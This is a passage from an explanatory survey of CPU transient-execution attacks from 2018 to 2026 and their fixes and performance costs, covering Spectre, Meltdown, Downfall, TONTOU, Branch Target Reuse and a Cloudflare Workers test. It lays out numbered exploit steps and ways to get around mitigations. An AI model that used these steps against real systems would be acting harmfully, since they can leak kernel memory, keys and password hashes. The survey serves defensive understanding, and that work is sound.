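Site isolation removes most of that data by giving each website its own process. A malicious page can still run variant 1 against its own process, but it finds little of anyone else's data there. Google turned site isolation on for most desktop Chrome users in mid-2018 and estimated that it increased memory use by 10% to 13%. The operating system still has to keep the processes apart, so site isolation works only with fixes such as page-table isolation and IBPB. Browsers also run WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs. Behrens found that the WebAssembly engines in use seemed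 either to rely on site isolation or to have no defence against transient execution attacks.

### How the fixes reached machines

How quickly a fix could reach a machine depended on who had to deliver it.

| Mitigation | Attack | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel page-table isolation | Meltdown | Operating system |
| Barriers and index masking | Variant 1 | Source code or compiler, then recompiled software |
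| Retpolines | Variant 2 | Recompiled kernel and programs |
| IBRS | Variant 2 against the kernel | Microcode and operating system, or new silicon for the enhanced version |
| IBPB | Variant 2 between programs | Microcode and operating system |
| Buffer clearing | MDS | Microcode and operating system |
| Disabling SMT | Attacks from the other thread on a core | A firmware or operating system setting |
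| Site isolation | Spectre from a web page | Browser |

Project Zero's private report of June 2017 gave the chip companies time to prepare. They and the large software companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. Researchers at Graz University of Technology, including some of Meltdown's discoverers, had already published an earlier form of page-table isolation in 2017. They called it KAISER and designed it to stop programs from finding the kernel's addresses. Linux developers work in public, and late in 2017 outsiders noticed them rushing to add a version of KAISER even though it slowed computers. The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel processors had a serious design flaw. Google and the other discoverers published the next day, six days early, while many fixes were still unfinished.

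Microcode updates caused the worst trouble. The chip company usually sends an update to the computer maker, which tests it and releases it as new firmware, although an operating system can also load microcode at startup. On 22 January 2018, Intel told computer makers and customers to stop installing its variant 2 microcode on Haswell and Broadwell machines because it was causing unexpected reboots. Microsoft then issued a Windows update to switch off the protection that relied on this microcode. Intel released corrected versions over the following weeks.

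Some machines never got the microcode. In April 2018, Intel announced that it had stopped developing updates for several older families, including Penryn and Bloomfield, introduced about a decade earlier. It said some designs made a fix impractical, system software support was limited, and customers mostly used these chips in closed systems. Owners could still install page-table isolation and retpolines, which do not need new microcode, but they had no IBRS or IBPB.

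Intel said in March 2018 that redesigned processors would follow later that year. But new processors protect only those who buy them, and Behrens expected processors from 2017 and earlier to remain in use for years. Long periods of secrecy before publication also remained common. According to CyberInsider, the discoverers of Branch Privilege Injection told Intel about it in September 2024 and published about eight months later, in May 2025.

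### Measured costs

Tests in January 2018 on Intel's eighth-generation Core processors, then its newest, showed slowdowns of 2% to 14%. Older computers tended to slow down more. Behrens ran a wider set of tests, turning off Linux's mitigations one at a time to find out which caused the slowdown. Results from the same machine could vary by as much as the slowdowns being measured, so each test had to run many times before the average settled.

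| Workload | Slowdown in Behrens's tests |
|---|---|
| LEBench, a set of operating system tasks | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
| Octane 2, JavaScript in Firefox | 15% to 25%, with little change between generations |
| LEBench inside a virtual machine | Host mitigations changed the result by no more than 3% either way |
| Virtual machine using an emulated disk | Median under 2% |
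| PARSEC, heavy computation in one program | Usually within 0.5% and never above 2% |

The slowdown on LEBench shrank because newer Intel chips are not vulnerable to Meltdown or MDS, so Linux no longer has to switch page tables or clear buffers on them, rather than because engineers made the old fixes much faster. AMD's chips never needed either fix. The JavaScript slowdown shrank little because the newest processors Behrens tested were still vulnerable to variant 1 and Speculative Store Bypass. Part of the browser slowdown also came from a Linux default that applied the Speculative Store Bypass mitigation to Firefox. Linux 5.16 dropped that default in January 2022, so the slowdown should be smaller on later kernels.

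Behrens was optimistic in January 2022, because attacks found after 2018 had either been fixed quickly in hardware or could be fixed in software with little loss of performance. The next two years were less encouraging. In March 2022, researchers disclosed Branch History Injection, a new form of variant 2. Tom's Hardware, citing tests by the Linux news site Phoronix, reported that the revised fixes reduced performance by up to 35% on Intel processors and under 10% on AMD's.

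In July, *RETBLEED*, by Wikner and Razavi, showed that attackers could misdirect the return instructions on which retpolines depend. The Linux fixes added up to 14% overhead on the affected AMD chips (Zen 1, Zen 1+ and Zen 2) and up to 39% on Intel's sixth- to eighth-generation Core chips. *Benchmarking The Linux Mitigated Performance For Retbleed* (Larabel, 2022) found that the fixes made the PostgreSQL database noticeably slower and switching between programs far slower. Intel told IT Pro that Windows already had the necessary mitigations by default (*Retbleed hardware-level flaw brings overhead woe to Intel and AMD*). On the affected Intel chips, Linux had to turn to IBRS, which its developers had rejected as too slow in 2018, so part of the 39% was overhead that Linux had previously avoided.

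Downfall, disclosed in August 2023, affected Intel chips from Skylake to Rocket Lake. It leaked data through the gather instruction, which collects values from scattered places in memory. Its discoverer, Daniel Moghimi, wrote that according to Intel the microcode fix could add up to 50% overhead to some workloads. The overhead depends on how heavily a program uses gather, and many programs barely use it.

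The fix for Branch Privilege Injection, which exploits delays in how the predictor records privilege levels, slowed processors less. The discoverers, quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*, measured a slowdown of up to 2.7% from Intel's microcode update on an Alder Lake chip. The software alternatives they tested slowed chips by between 1.6% on Coffee Lake Refresh and 8.3% on Rocket Lake. Some accounts say the fix itself slows chips by up to 8%, but that figure comes from one of these alternatives. According to CyberInsider, the slower option combined retpolines with another predictor control. Intel said in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) that in its own tests the update's effect was within normal variation between runs. Both results could be right, since the 2.7% came from LMBench, which concentrates on operating system tasks,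 and Intel used standard benchmarks.

### Why costs vary

How often a program enters the kernel explains much of the spread. On the Broadwell chip, page-table isolation and buffer clearing together add about 1,022 cycles to each system call, which is 0.43 microseconds at 2.4 GHz. A program that made a million system calls per second would take 43% longer, while one that made 10,000 would take 0.4% longer, which would be hard to detect. Databases and web servers often use the kernel heavily, but a program that spends hours on a calculation may hardly use it.

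This also explains why virtual machines did well in Behrens's tests. LEBench made millions of system calls per second, but the disk test exited the virtual machine only tens of thousands of times per second. JavaScript is different because its masks run at every array access, whether or not the program enters the kernel.

Occasionally a fix leaves performance unchanged or even improves it. Linux used to postpone saving a program's floating-point registers, which hold numbers with fractions, until another program needed them. The LazyFP attack made this unsafe, so Linux now saves them at every switch between programs. Modern processors have fast instructions for saving them, and some workloads sped up after the change.

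Headline figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the workload, the processor and the fixes already in place. A cloud company may care most about the worst case. Speakers at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference argued in *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* that complete protection against a hostile virtual machine would require flushing several buffers very frequently and halting the other thread on a core. They called the performance loss unacceptable in realistic conditions.

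Protection with less slowdown is possible, at least in prototypes. Behrens helped build Ward, an experimental kernel that gives each process a page table with only that process's share of the kernel's data. Ward can handle many system calls using only this table, without the usual mitigations, and switches to the full table only when necessary. This removed up to half the overhead on older processors. *Janus* (Ouyang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that uses pointer authentication, an Arm feature that checks a signature on an address before the program uses it. The compiler makes the check fail when the processor has mispredicted a branch, and the failure stops the speculation. On an Arm test board, it slowed a standard set of compute-heavy programs by 3.85% on average and real applications by 2.97% to 7.80%. It does not protect against attacks such as Speculative Store Bypass.

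Such designs are slow to come into use. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, observes that newer proposals tend to be faster and more comprehensive, but older mitigations remain the most popular. Randal warns that this could lead to generations of hardware slowed by accumulated fixes and still vulnerable to new variants. Behrens's LEBench results are evidence against the warning about speed, because new processors no longer needed some of the fixes that caused large slowdowns. Retbleed and Branch History Injection support the warning about new variants.

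### GhostRace and the fix that Linux declined

Maintainers sometimes decide that a known weakness is not worth fixing. GhostRace, published in 2024, is an example. Operating systems use locks to keep two threads from working on the same data at once, and a thread that finds a lock taken has to wait. In Linux, the code that takes a lock ends in a conditional branch. Ragab, Mambretti and colleagues trained the branch predictor to predict that the lock was free. The processor then speculatively ran the protected code for one thread while another thread was still running it.

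This can bring back bugs that the lock should prevent. For example, one thread may have freed a block of memory but not yet erased its pointer to the block. The attacker interrupts that thread, fills the freed block with chosen data, and gets a second thread to follow the old pointer speculatively. Ragab and colleagues kept the first thread from finishing by flooding its core with interrupts. Their attack leaked kernel memory at 12 KB/s, and a scan of the Linux kernel found 1,283 places with potentially exploitable code.

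One proposed fix adds an `lfence` instruction to the code that takes a lock. This two-line change would protect every lock in the kernel that uses that code. It slowed the LMBench benchmarks by about 5% on average. Opening and closing a file took 11% longer and the delay in TCP connections rose by 14%, while reading memory took no longer.

Linux developers had no immediate plans to adopt the change because of performance concerns, according to *GhostRace*, a summary by VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the attack. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, said, "There's security, and then there's just being ridiculous." The developers did limit the flood of interrupts, but VUSec's experiments indicated that this does not completely fix the vulnerability. AMD replied that existing variant 1 mitigations apply. The Xen project, which makes software for running virtual machines, released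 patches but left them off by default.

The developers had reasons for doubt. The vulnerable code in the demonstration belongs to a driver for NFC, the short-range radio that phones use for payments. The researchers tried three NFC devices, but none used that code, so they added a system call that ran it. Their scan also could not determine how many of the 1,283 places an attacker could reach. The slowdown, by contrast, would affect every Linux machine that adopted the change.

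But the two-line change removes the need to find out which places are reachable. Checking them one by one would take a great deal of work, and the scan may have missed some. The change's 5% overhead is also small compared with the 95% that Ubuntu's default mitigations add on LMBench, according to an estimate the researchers cite. The decision to leave it out is defensible as long as nobody demonstrates the attack on unmodified kernel code, but it gives users less choice. They can change a setting for the SMT and Speculative Store Bypass protections, whereas anyone who wants the GhostRace fix has to patch and rebuild the kernel.

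## Attacks that got past the fixes, 2018 to 2026

The fixes of 2018 stopped the attacks published by then, but each fix depended on an assumption about how processors behave. Researchers disproved many of these assumptions over the next eight years. Some of the new attacks, like Meltdown, read data that should have been out of reach, this time from the processor's internal buffers. Others, like Spectre variant 2, controlled the branch predictor, but in new ways.

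### Old data in internal buffers

Page-table isolation stops Meltdown by removing the address it needs to reach the secret, but microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) works without one. When a load cannot finish normally, for example because its page is missing, an affected Intel processor may briefly pass on whatever value a small internal buffer still holds. That value may belong to another program or to the kernel. The attacker recovers it through the cache, as in Meltdown, but has little control over which data comes out, so they sample the buffers repeatedly while the victim runs.

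Intel's fix of clearing the buffers works only if the company knows every place where old data can remain. In Downfall, the gather instruction exposed data from another internal buffer, which serves the wide registers that processors use to handle several numbers at once. Encryption software uses these registers heavily. Moghimi used the flaw to steal keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran on the same core as the attacking program.

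AMD's chips were immune to MDS, but in July 2025 AMD disclosed a related group of flaws, the Transient Scheduler Attacks, in its Zen 3 and Zen 4 designs. On these chips, a load can signal that it has finished before its data is valid. The scheduler, which decides when instructions can start, then releases the instructions waiting for the load, and they briefly use an old value. According to AMD, later loads that use this value do not bring anything into the cache, so an attacker has to infer the value from how long other instructions take. AMD's repair, like Intel's for MDS, combines new microcode with the `verw` instruction.

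Floating Point Divider State Sampling followed in April 2026. As its name indicates, it concerns data left in the circuit that divides numbers with fractions, another part of the processor that holds intermediate results.

### Assumptions about the branch predictor

Attacks on the predictor have followed a similar course, but the repairs are more complicated because the processor needs to keep making predictions.

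| Protection | What it assumed | Attack that showed otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Retpolines | The processor predicts returns only from the return stack buffer | Retbleed (2022) |
| Enhanced IBRS | Separating predictions by privilege level is enough, even if branch history carries over | Branch History Injection (2022) |
| Clearing or isolating branch history | Kernel code will not mistrain the kernel's own branches | Training Solo (May 2025) |
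| Privilege labels on predictions | The predictor attaches the right label | Branch Privilege Injection (May 2025) |
| Separation of virtual machines from their host | Protecting the host's kernel is enough | VMScape (September 2025) |
| Cleaning the predictor before use | Nothing can retrain it between cleaning and use | TONTOU (August 2026) |
| Checks on newly compiled code | The processor will enter the code only where the compiler intended | Branch Target Reuse (September 2026) |

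Retbleed exploited returns that the processor did not predict from the return stack buffer. On Intel chips, the attack relied on the buffer running empty, because the processor then used predictions that an attacker could influence. Linux later offered a repair that tracks the depth of function calls and refills the buffer before it runs empty. On AMD chips, the attacker trained a branch that shared a predictor entry with the victim's return. *TONTOU*, a 2026 MIT paper by Trujillo and Yan, traces the repairs that followed Retbleed.

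AMD's first repair sent every return in the kernel through one shared return instruction and cleared the predictor's entry for it whenever a program entered the kernel. But AMD's predictor can predict a branch at an address where there is none. If it predicts a call there, the processor adds a return address to the return stack buffer before decoding the instruction and finding that it is not a call. An attack named Inception used these false predictions to fill the buffer with an address of the attacker's choice. AMD then introduced the safe return, a routine that places a harmless address at the top of the buffer just before each return.

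On Intel's newer chips, enhanced IBRS kept a program's predictions out of the kernel, but the branch history that helps select a prediction still carried over into the kernel. In Branch History Injection, the attacker's program makes a chosen series of jumps before a system call. The kernel's next indirect branch then matches a prediction entry that another kernel branch created, and the processor speculatively jumps to the wrong kernel code. Arm's equivalent protection had the same weakness.

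Developers at first considered this attack infeasible if ordinary users could not load eBPF programs into the kernel. In 2024, the paper "InSpectre Gadget" presented a tool that searches for usable gadgets, along with an exploit built from code already in the kernel. In response, Intel recommended a loop that clears the branch history on every kernel entry or, on newer chips, a hardware control that isolates it.

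Training Solo got around this separation by making the kernel train its own branch predictions. Even perfect isolation between the kernel and user programs does not help if the misleading branch and the victim branch are both in the kernel. In some versions, the attacker installs a filter written in classic BPF, the simpler predecessor of eBPF, and the kernel runs the filter's jumps. Another version uses hardware flaws that let direct jumps, whose destinations are fixed, train predictions for indirect ones. Red Hot Cyber reported leak rates of up to 17 KB/s for kernel memory and 8.5 KB/s for the memory of a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

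One of those flaws affects only indirect branches in the lower half of a cache line, so software can avoid it by placing those branches in the upper half. According to VUSec's *Training Solo*, Intel also had to fix the IBPB barrier, because attackers could bypass it on the affected chips.

Branch Privilege Injection attacked the privilege labels on branch predictions, which enhanced IBRS depends on. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)*, the predictor learns a branch's outcome and its privilege level asynchronously. If a program runs a branch and immediately enters the kernel, the predictor may process the branch after the switch and label the prediction as the kernel's, so an attacker can plant predictions for the kernel from an ordinary program. The exploit read kernel memory on up-to-date Linux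 systems across six generations of Intel processors, at 5.6 KiB/s on the Raptor Cove core. Other variants crossed the boundary between a virtual machine and its hypervisor or got past the IBPB barrier.

VMScape exploited a boundary that the earlier fixes had covered only partly. On many Linux hosts, the kernel runs the virtual machine while an ordinary program, QEMU, imitates its disks and other devices. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, found that a virtual machine could influence predictions inside QEMU on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and on Intel's Coffee Lake. On a Zen 4 host, they read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process, including disk encryption keys, at 32 bytes per second, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering.

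The researchers reported that selectively flushing the predictor prevents VMScape with little slowdown in common cases. The barrier that flushes it already existed, but Linux had not been using it at this boundary. In its security announcement *VMSCAPE* (2025), Intel said that existing mitigations were sufficient and that its engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them.

### TONTOU: retraining the predictor after cleaning

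There is always a gap between when a processor neutralizes a prediction and when it uses it. Trujillo and Yan named their class of attacks TONTOU after this gap between "neutralization" and use. A protection that works on kernel entry may leave a long gap, because the kernel can run a lot of code before it reaches the vulnerable branch. The safe return leaves a gap of only two instructions, totaling six bytes. In both cases, developers assumed that an attacker could not influence the predictor during the gap.

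Interrupts make that possible. An interrupt is a signal, for example from a timer or a network card, that makes the processor pause its current work and run a kernel routine called an interrupt handler. Linux lets ordinary programs set timers in steps of a nanosecond, so an attacker can try to make a timer expire inside the gap. The handler then runs there and retrains the predictor.

Against an AMD Zen 2 processor, the attack combines this technique with Inception:

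1. The attacker trains the predictor to expect calls at a point in the interrupt handler where there are none.
2. The attacker sets a timer and makes a system call with arguments that leave chosen values in two registers.
3. The kernel reaches a safe return and places a harmless address at the top of the return stack buffer.
4. The timer expires before the return instruction runs. While the processor runs the handler, the imaginary calls fill the buffer with the address of a gadget.
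5. The handler finishes and the kernel resumes its return. The processor speculatively runs the gadget, which reads a secret and loads a cache line that depends on it.

Timing an interrupt to hit six bytes of code takes many attempts. Trujillo and Yan kept their program in step with the interrupts by making it wait for each one before starting the next round. On the other thread of the same core, they ran a program that pushed the safe-return code out of the nearby caches, so that the processor spent longer in those six bytes. With the `write` system call, about 2% of the time the interrupt landed there and the attacker controlled both registers.

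The attacker also needed two gadgets to read a whole byte. The first multiplied the secret byte by eight before using it as an address, so eight neighbouring values shared each 64-byte cache line and the attacker learned only the upper five bits. The second revealed the other three bits.

On a Zen 2 desktop running Linux 6.14 with default protections, the attack took a median of about nine minutes to find the kernel's randomized addresses and succeeded in all ten trials. It then read 4,096 bytes of test data at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy, using all eight cores at once. In another test, it located `/etc/shadow`, which holds password hashes, in five of ten trials, taking 18 minutes on average. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can try to crack offline. Reading a 100-character hash at that rate would take less than 20 seconds, although the attacker would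 probably have to read it several times to correct the errors.

Trujillo and Yan also tested whether interrupts could cause mispredictions on other processors. They used their own kernel module and ran 100 trials of 100,000 rounds each.

| Processor | Protection | Rounds with the intended misprediction |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe return | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | Safe return | 0% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Clearing branch history in software | 0.037% |
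| Intel Arrow Lake | Isolating branch history in hardware | 0.22% |

The attack failed on Zen 4 because this form of Inception does not reach the top entry of that chip's return stack buffer. On Intel's chips, the interrupt handler's jumps altered the branch history. Injecting the same interrupt before the training branch and again before the victim branch could give both branches the same history, so that the victim branch followed the training branch's prediction.

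The Intel results are far from a complete attack. The researchers put both branches in their own module and lengthened the gap by having the kernel copy 8,192 bytes during it. A real attacker would need a gadget at a place the kernel legitimately jumps to, and an indirect branch that the kernel reaches with suitable values in its registers. Earlier work found examples of both in Linux, but Trujillo and Yan did not combine them into an exploit that reads data from an Intel machine.

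The researchers told AMD and Intel in February 2026. AMD said it planned a kernel patch, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported. Possible repairs include putting a harmless address back in the return stack buffer at the end of each interrupt, or returning the interrupted code to the start of the cleaning sequence.

Intel paid the researchers a reward but decided against new mitigations, because practical exploitation "depends on many factors". In its August announcement, *TONTOU* (2026), Intel classed the behaviour with branch history attacks that its existing guidance covers. Arm told the researchers that the technique was "passive leakage", which Arm does not actively protect against.

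Intel's decision is reasonable on the published evidence, but it leaves a known weakness unfixed. Trujillo and Yan object that Intel's guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default protections do not stop the technique. Branch History Injection also seemed infeasible without eBPF until researchers found enough suitable code in the kernel.

The flaw would be harder to fix on Intel's older chips. Clearing the branch history after every interrupt could make the attack easier, because the history would be the same each time and the wrong prediction would be easier to reproduce. Newer chips have an instruction that acts as a barrier for branch history, and Trujillo and Yan expect it to work if the kernel runs it just before leaving the interrupt handler. Blocking interrupts throughout the kernel would also prevent the attack, but it would make the system much less responsive.

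### Branch Target Reuse: predictions that outlive their code

Branch Target Reuse exploits just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs. Browsers use them for JavaScript, and the Linux kernel uses one for BPF filters. When a JIT compiler no longer needs a piece of code, it frees the memory and may later put different code there. The processor makes sure that it officially runs the new instructions, but it may keep predictions that point to the old ones.

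VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes two complete exploits against the Linux kernel, both using classic BPF. Linux still lets ordinary programs install classic BPF filters for seccomp, a feature that restricts which system calls a program can make. The simpler exploit works as follows:

1. The attacker installs a filter and makes the kernel run it. The predictor records the address where the filter's code starts.
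2. The attacker removes the filter and installs a second one, which partly overlaps the same memory but starts at a different address.
3. When the kernel runs the second filter, the processor predicts the old starting address, which now lies in the middle of the new code.
4. The processor speculatively starts there and interprets constants in the filter as instructions. The attacker chose those constants so that they form a gadget.

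The second filter passes the kernel's check because it is harmless when it runs from its proper start. The attacker can therefore supply the gadget instead of searching the kernel for one, which is one of the main difficulties of a Spectre attack. Linux has an optional protection that disguises constants in BPF programs. VUSec's second exploit got past it by hiding instructions in the filter's jump distances.

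VUSec says its exploit leaks 8 bytes per second, but TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* reports an "expected leakage rate" of 5.7 KB/s on Intel's Raptor Cove core and 5.4 KB/s on Lion Cove, roughly 700 times as fast. VUSec's figure is the better guide to the demonstrated attack because it comes from the researchers and fits their description of how they avoided reading much data.

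Their demonstration first ran `su`, a program that checks passwords, to load the root password hash into memory. The exploit then followed the kernel's list of running programs until it found `su`, and searched only that program's pages for the hash. ilSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux* gives an average time of three minutes on Raptor Cove and five on Lion Cove. At 8 bytes per second, the exploit could read about 1,440 bytes in three minutes.

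To use the Spectre-v2 BTR attack, an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, but needs no special privileges. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* notes that turning off eBPF for ordinary users does not help, because Docker, Chrome and other software still depend on classic BPF. The researchers observed the underlying behaviour on all the Intel, AMD and Arm processors they tested, but their complete exploits work only on Intel processors.

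They had less success with other JIT compilers. In Firefox's engine, WebAssembly constants sit in the same memory as executable code, and the researchers could make the processor speculatively run them. They estimated a leak rate of tens of bytes per second but did not build a full browser attack. Oracle's GraalVM, which can run untrusted programs in a sandbox, masks every memory access to defend against Spectre. A stale prediction let the processor jump past the mask to the load after it. But in the experiments, GraalVM's own compilation and memory management cleared the stale predictions before an attacker could use them.

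The hardware vendors replied that software should use existing mechanisms such as IBPB. Linux now issues an IBPB on all cores when a classic BPF program is about to reuse memory from BPF code that has already run. According to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, this change was in the kernel by July 2026, about two months before the researchers published. Oracle randomizes where GraalVM places its code. Mozilla considered using IBPB in Firefox but prioritized site isolation.

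The Linux repair depends on the Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier (IBPB) working correctly. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) showed that faulty microcode on Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores let some return predictions survive the barrier. Training Solo and Branch Privilege Injection exposed further failures in 2025. A machine therefore needs current microcode as well as a current kernel.

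### A production defence at Cloudflare

Cloudflare Workers is a service that runs customers' JavaScript programs on servers around the world. To start programs quickly, it puts those of thousands of customers in a single process and relies on the JavaScript engine to keep them apart. Browser makers abandoned this arrangement in favour of site isolation, but Cloudflare kept it and added other defences. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues tested whether those defences worked on the live service. The researchers, from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh, attacked only programs they had written themselves.

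Cloudflare froze the clock while a customer's program was computing, and it allowed neither shared memory nor extra threads, which could serve as a substitute clock. It also measured how each program used the branch predictor and caches, and moved suspicious programs into separate processes. An earlier attack had leaked only 120 bits per hour. Cloudflare assumed that an attacker would have to run a program many times to learn anything useful, and that the measurements would reveal the attack before then.

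Schwarzl and colleagues got around the frozen clock by getting the time from another program over a network connection. Their most accurate clock ran on the same physical machine, in a different Cloudflare product that let them read the processor's cycle counter. The difference between one cache hit and one miss was still far too small to measure this way. To enlarge it, they used each secret bit to put the cache in one of two states, then ran a long series of loads that kept missing in only one of them. The median difference over 28 hours of tests was 1.17 milliseconds.

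Cloudflare's monitoring failed for two reasons. It moved a suspicious program only after the program had finished, but a feature called Durable Objects let the attacker keep a program running for more than 20 hours. It also divided its counts of suspicious events by a measure of how much code the program was using. The constant requests to the remote clock used a lot of ordinary code, which brought the ratio below the alarm threshold.

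The attack read memory at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times as fast as the earlier attack, with 99.16% accuracy. The researchers used it to steal an access token, a string that proves a user's identity to a website, from another program in the same process. Stealing a 300-character token would take 200 seconds at the top rate.

The test conditions favoured the attack. The researchers kept both programs on one machine and ran the speed tests at night, when its processors were 10% to 25% busy. During the day, the attack ran more slowly and failed more often in its early stages. Cloudflare also used similar AMD processors across its servers, which helped because an attack tuned on one machine was likely to work on another.

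Cloudflare responded by improving its monitoring and changing how programs refer to memory. The JavaScript engine now uses short offsets within a limited region instead of the full addresses that this gadget needed. Cloudflare also began using memory protection keys, a hardware feature that labels regions of memory and blocks access from code without the matching key. Only about 12 keys are available for thousands of customers. Assigning them at random would block only about 92% of accesses between customers, so Cloudflare rotates the keys so that neighbouring regions never share one. Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed that the new address scheme stops their gadget, but they think attackers could still build others from parts of the engine that do not yet use it.

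### Evidence of use in real attacks

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in Workers. The Hacker News reported that this finding covered the last three years. In its response to TONTOU, Intel said it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Both companies have an interest in reassuring their customers, and each statement concerns a particular weakness. The statements are weak evidence that no attack took place, because reading memory through a side channel does not alter the victim's data and may leave little trace. The test attack on Workers did not set off Cloudflare's monitoring.

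Such attacks are still likely to be rare, because the attacker has to run code on the victim's machine, often on the same core, and adapt the exploit to a particular processor and kernel. An ordinary software bug or a stolen password will often give the same access with less work. On a personal computer, a malicious program can usually read the user's own files without any processor flaw. The danger is greater on shared servers, where customers who do not trust one another run code on the same processors, and an attacker can get onto the victim's machine by renting space.

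## Why one flaw affects many processors at once

An attack such as Branch Target Reuse has to be adapted to a particular processor and kernel, but the weakness behind it may be present in chips from several companies. Kovacs (2026) named three vendors in the headline *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, although VUSec's complete exploits worked only on Intel's processors. Flaws become shared when a company reuses a circuit block in later products, a designer licenses a core to many chipmakers, or rival designers independently adopt the same optimisation.

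### Circuit blocks reused over generations

Downfall, the leak through Intel's gather instruction, is a clear case of design reuse. It affected eleven Intel product lines, from Skylake in 2015 to Rocket Lake in 2021. Eight of them, including Kaby Lake, Coffee Lake and Cascade Lake, use the Skylake core with modest changes, so they are effectively one processor family. The other three, Ice Lake, Tiger Lake and Rocket Lake, have a substantially redesigned core but were also vulnerable. Intel presumably kept the relevant part of the gather circuitry, but it does not publish its designs in enough detail for outsiders to check.

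Reusing a processor block saves the cost of designing a new one, and a block that has worked in millions of machines is less likely to contain ordinary bugs. But the tests for such bugs compare a processor's official results with the rules of the instruction set. A block that computes correctly but leaks data through timing passes these tests, so a long record of use is poor evidence that it protects secret data.

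Meltdown affected processors from the longest span of years. Press reports in January 2018 said it affected nearly every Intel processor since 1995, the exceptions being Itanium and Atom chips from before 2013. That range was inferred from how the processors work, because nobody had tested two decades of products. AMD had a similar problem over a shorter period with Inception, which affected every generation from Zen 1, released in 2017, to Zen 4.

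Repairs carry forward in the same way. After Intel corrected Meltdown in hardware, later generations kept the correction.

### Cores licensed to many makers

A company can also sell chips without designing the cores inside them. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested two RISC-V boards with such chips. One has an ESWIN chip with four P550 cores, which SiFive designed. The other, Sipeed's Lichee Pi 4A, has a chip with four XuanTie C910 cores from T-Head, a division of the Chinese company Alibaba. A flaw in either core's design affects every chip and board that uses the core, whichever company sells them.

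T-Head's C910 and the related C920 have a serious flaw, which researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, disclosed in August 2024 under the name GhostWrite. T-Head had made a mistake in the vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and a program could use them to write to physical memory regardless of page permissions. The flaw does not involve speculation. According to *GhostWrite, a Serious Flaw in the T-Head XuanTie C910 and C920 Cores*, an article on the electronics site Hackster, an attacker could read and write any memory location, and the affected products included popular single-board computers.

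The makers of those computers had not caused the problem and could do little about it. The only remedy was to turn off the vector instructions, but according to CISPA, doing so also made core functions of the processors unusable. Michael Schwarz, one of the discoverers, pointed out that engineers write processors as code. He wanted the bugs published so that they would not spread to other designs.

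Licensing can also spread a good decision. Meltdown failed on Arm's Cortex-A53, so companies that had licensed that core got a design without the flaw, whereas the faster Cortex-A75 was vulnerable.

### The same optimisation in rival designs

Spectre affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors because all three companies let their processors act on predicted branches and did not undo the resulting changes to the cache when a prediction was wrong. Processors can share this flaw without sharing a circuit. Any designer who wants a fast processor has a strong reason to let it act on predictions, and before 2018 few saw a reason to undo the cache changes.

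Floating Point Value Injection, disclosed in June 2021, is a narrower example. Some calculations, such as those with denormals (numbers extremely close to zero), need extra work. Before the correct result is ready, the processor may pass a wrong one to later instructions. An attacker who controls the inputs can choose that wrong value and so influence what the victim's code does transiently. Modern x86 processors from Intel and AMD had this flaw, as did some Arm designs.

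How widely a flaw spreads depends largely on how many designers made the choice behind it. Every fast general-purpose processor predicts branches, and Spectre affects nearly all of them. Meltdown exploits a late permission check that many designers used but some, including AMD, did not. Many flaws are likewise shared by some designs but not all. In 2026, researchers tested 18 microarchitectures against a cache attack that needs no timer and found 12 of them affected.

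These choices are only partly independent. Engineers at rival companies read the same published research, such as Tomasulo's 1967 work, tune their chips for the same benchmarks and struggle with the same slow memory, so they can arrive at the same solution without copying a circuit. Adding another supplier therefore gives less protection than it would if designers chose fully independently.

### Which processors each flaw affected

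The table covers nine prominent flaws. "None known" means nobody has reported the flaw on other companies' processors, which is weaker evidence than a test showing they are safe.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Intel | AMD | Other designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre variants 1 and 2 | January 2018 | Nearly all out-of-order designs | Nearly all out-of-order designs | Many Arm cores, IBM Power and Z, SiFive P550, T-Head C910 and C920 |
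| Meltdown | January 2018 | Most designs up to the eighth-generation Core | None | IBM Power, Arm Cortex-A75, some Apple and Samsung cores |
| Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) | May 2019 | Most designs up to Coffee Lake, with some forms on later chips | None | None known |
| Floating Point Value Injection | June 2021 | Modern x86 processors | Modern x86 processors | Some Arm designs |
| Retbleed | July 2022 | Sixth- to eighth-generation Core | Zen 1, Zen 1+ and Zen 2 | None known |
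| Zenbleed | July 2023 | None | Zen 2 only | None known |
| Inception | August 2023 | None | Zen 1 to Zen 4 | None known |
| Downfall | August 2023 | Skylake to Rocket Lake | None | None known |
| GhostWrite | August 2024 | None | None | T-Head C910 and C920 |

Five of the nine flaws affected only one designer's processors. The nine are a selection of well-known cases, so this proportion is weak evidence about flaws in general. A shared name can also make a flaw look more similar across companies than it is. Retbleed, for example, covers both Intel and AMD, but the attack and its fixes worked differently on each company's chips.

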